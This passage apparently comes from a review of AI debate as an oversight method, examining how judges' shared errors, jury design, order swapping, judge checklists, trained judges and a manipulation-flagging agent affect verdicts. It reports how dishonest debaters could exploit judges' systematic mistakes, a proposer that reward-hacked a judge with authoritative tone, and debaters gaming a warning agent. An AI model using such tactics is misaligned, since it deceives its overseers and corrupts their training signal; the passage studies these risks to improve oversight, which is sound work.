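| 9 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% | 70% |

When judges share some of their mistakes, enlarging the jury soon removes nearly all the random errors, and adding more judges then brings no further improvement. The remaining 20% are questions that every judge gets wrong, and these are the errors that debaters can learn to exploit.

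On questions that most people get wrong, a jury is more likely than a single judge to reach the wrong verdict, as Condorcet's theorem implies. If 60% of potential judges would accept a particular false answer, it wins 60% of the time with one judge but 85% of the time with a majority vote of 25, so training on the jury's verdicts would favour it more strongly.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and calls for solutions. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper presents diverse juries as a possible defence but warns that biases the jurors share would limit it. It leaves open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should confer, and whether people and AI models should serve together.

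### Human juries after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested three arrangements in their experiment on unfamiliar science. Some people read a debate and voted independently. Others read one and then discussed it for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. The third arrangement put one person with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers.

| How people decided | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
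|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Weighted voting was the most accurate method, but most of its gain of nearly 20 points came from the debate, because the first two columns compare the same groups before and after reading it. After a debate, the people whose votes Carro and colleagues combined were individually right 61.3% of the time. Voting therefore added about 1 point and weighting by confidence about 4. The published percentages imply only about 72 group decisions, so a difference of 4 points could easily be chance.

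If three judges were each right 61.3% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. The actual result was lower, at 62.5%. This could be because people tend to be wrong about the same questions, but the difference could also be due to chance.

Discussion made no measurable difference in either format. By contrast, it greatly improved performance on the Wason card task, where one person who sees the answer can demonstrate it to the others. Jurors who have all read the same debate may have little to add to it, and on a question of fact they cannot prove their answer to one another. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from longer discussions or from jurors with different expertise.

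### AI juries that conform

The AI juries had three or seven members. Carro and colleagues gave each juror a true or a false belief about the topic, with the majority outnumbering the minority by one. In half of the juries, the majority held the false belief.

When all three jurors were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority voting was right 53.8% of the time after a debate and weighted voting 55.3%. These figures are weak evidence of how well the models judge, because the jurors usually followed their assigned belief. Half the juries had a false majority, and those juries were nearly certain to be wrong. The experiment confirms that voting does not remove an error most jurors share. Juries of seven were not reliably better than juries of three.

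Discussion led some jurors to conform to the majority. In juries of three identical models, 25.1% of jurors in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the jury had to reach consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came mainly from juries in which most members had the correct answer, where accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%.

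Lone dissenters did not hold out more often when they were right. In the identical juries of three that did not need consensus, 25.8% of minority jurors with the true belief gave up the correct answer, while 17.7% of those with the false belief adopted it. Carro and colleagues suggest that this challenges the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The evidence is weak, because the difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for the jurors' confidence, and the models may have held some assigned beliefs more firmly than others.

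Mixed juries did better than juries of identical jurors. With seven jurors drawn from five different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, while accuracy in juries of seven identical jurors fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed juries of seven, 27.8% of minority jurors who were wrong switched to the right answer, while only 11.1% of those who were right switched to a wrong one.

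This is the most encouraging result for diverse juries, but its cause is unclear. The mixed jurors were also given different personal backgrounds in their prompts, so the benefit could come from the models or the backgrounds. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed juries. Their debaters also argued for fixed statements, whereas debaters in training could look for claims that fool all five models. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial that juries resist such claims, but this experiment could not test whether they do.

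### How closely AI judges' mistakes agree

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, directly measured how much AI judges' errors coincide. They asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference verdicts. Some juries were one model asked the same question several times, with settings that made its answers vary. They then calculated an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors in the votes are independent and 1 if the votes are always all right or all wrong.

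On a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models. A standard formula for correlated measurements shows how little the extra votes add. With *K* judges,

equivalent number of independent judges = *K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ].

Five votes with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04. The observed accuracy fits this. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

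Combining models from different companies also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent, so using different companies' models doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Yang and colleagues gave all the models the same instructions, which may have led them into similar mistakes. Their judges compared finished responses rather than reading debates, so ρ could differ when an opponent points out errors. It could be lower if different judges notice different objections, or higher if the same trick works on all of them.

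Nobody seems to have measured ρ for people judging AI debates. Researchers could do so fairly easily by showing the same debates to many people and recording which ones each person misjudges. Developers could then decide whether to pay for more judges or look for different ones. They can't decide this from average accuracy alone, as the first row of the table on juries shows.

### Reversing the order of the arguments

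When researchers know that something irrelevant affects a verdict, they can sometimes let both sides benefit from it equally. Speaking order is the simplest case. If a judge favours whoever speaks first, the honest side gains when it opens and loses when it replies, so running the debate in both orders nearly cancels the effect. If the debaters' reward is the average over both orders, neither can gain from its position.

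Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in each round, so the same arguments could be presented in either order. When each debater replies to what the other has just said, reversing the order changes the arguments, so the experimenters have to run a second debate.

Swapping the order of the two responses is worthwhile even with strong AI judges. The best MiniMax model that Yang and colleagues tested still changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap, and the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32%. But swapping the order doesn't correct a judge's prejudice against one of the answers.

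### Written rules for judges

A checklist could remind judges what to look for and what to disregard. Kenton and colleagues gave the judge similar written rules in DeepMind's training experiment. When the judge worked without a critic, they told it to decide only by whether the original answer was correct and to "Ignore persuasive language." The proposer still learned to win approval with an authoritative tone, so the instruction did not stop reward hacking.

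Another rule is more promising. The judge was to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced result from elsewhere without proving it, and the instructions warned that the proposer might cite results that don't exist. A judge can follow this rule by checking whether a proof is there, whereas ignoring persuasive language requires noticing its effect, which people and models often fail to do. Kenton and colleagues' published material on their instructions doesn't include a separate test of either rule, and there seems to be no published test of a checklist for people who judge AI debates.

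### Choosing and training judges

Developers can also select their judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped when the AI judge was above a threshold of capability. Barnes and Christiano screened human judges, as did Khan and colleagues. Screening can remove careless judges, but it is less likely to remove an error that careful people also make. If everyone who passes a test thinks in a similar way, their mistakes may become more alike.

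Training a judge against the debaters it will face addresses shared errors more directly. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* updates the 2018 image experiment with trained judges and compares debate with consultancy. When the judge did not learn, its accuracy fell in consultancy as the consultant became more capable, but stayed level in debate. When the judge trained against the current debaters or consultants, debate was only about as effective as consultancy.

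In that setting, a judge that keeps learning can provide much of the protection that an opponent would otherwise provide. Even when the judge did not learn, debate was barely better than showing it several random selections from the image and combining its verdicts. But training a judge requires the right answers, which developers have for pictures of known objects but not for the questions that make debate necessary. A judge that learns on easy questions might keep making the same mistakes on hard ones.

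People can learn from feedback too. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum post proposing an experiment, cites a 2021 review in which training of this kind moderately improved people's ability to tell when they were right. The post also proposes asking judges about each claim in a debate and calculating

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The measure separates the ability to tell true claims from false ones from a general readiness to agree. A judge who accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones has a d′ of 1. So does a judge who accepts 93% and 69%. If half the claims are true, accuracy is 67% for the first judge and 62% for the second, but they differ only in how easily they say yes. If judges moved from the first pattern to the second as debaters trained, the debaters would have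 made them more agreeable without making them any less able to tell truth from falsehood. Stricter standards might correct that, whereas a falling d′ would call for better evidence or different judges.

### An agent that warns of manipulation

The same post proposes adding a third AI agent, trained on data from psychology experiments, to estimate whether a claim is likely to exploit a human bias. The agent could withhold a suspicious claim from the judge, or show it with a warning and ask the judge to reconsider. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest letting the debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge. Neither idea has been tested in an experiment.

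False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are manipulative, and the agent catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 40 manipulative claims and 95 honest ones, so about 70% of its warnings would be wrong. If the agent blocked every claim it flagged, honest debaters would lose more material than dishonest ones. Showing a warning is safer, but a judge who trusted the warnings would still discount more honest claims than manipulative ones.

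Debaters could also exploit the agent. If they trained while it was in use, they would earn more reward for manipulation it didn't recognise, and for honest-looking arguments that led it to flag the other side. The post acknowledges that an agent trained on standard psychology tasks may not recognise manipulation in a long, free-form debate. A useful trial would have to measure both missed manipulation and false alarms, before and after the debaters trained against the agent.

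### Fewer judgements, made with more care

A judge who has to assess hundreds of statements will hurry. With three hours for a debate of 200 statements, the judge has less than a minute for each. If the debaters can narrow their dispute to one decisive step, the judge can spend all three hours on it, or nine judges can spend twenty minutes each.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that such savings are possible in theory for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. In their method, Alice writes out the output of every logic gate and Bob names a faulty one. This also works on any long calculation that the original rules require the judge to do. Most of the bits the judge then reads only give the location of the disputed step, so the judge makes essentially one decision.

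The amount the judge has to read can't fall much further. If the answer depends on all *n* bits, the judge must read at least about log₂ *n* of them, and choosing at random which bits to read barely lowers that minimum. These results assume debaters of unlimited ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether real language models can achieve similar savings, and how many questions people would have to answer when a problem involves human values.

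More time and more judges would reduce mistakes caused by haste or inattention, though UK AISI still lists as an open question whether spending longer on each judgement is worth having less training data. Mistakes that people make however long they think could do more damage in this format, because the verdict depends on a single step that a debater chooses. If judges would misjudge one step in a million, an argument with a billion steps gives a dishonest debater 1,000 such steps to choose from. The logic gates in the proof avoid this problem because anyone can check a gate against a short table, but few questions about medicine or politics reduce to steps that simple.

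Developers could use some of the time they save to find out which steps people misjudge. They could give expert teams several days to work on a sample of the deciding steps from real debates, then compare the teams' answers with the judges' verdicts. This would apply Irving's first suggestion for estimating ε to questions that trained debaters had chosen. The estimate would be too low if the experts shared the judges' mistakes, because the two groups would then agree on the wrong answer.
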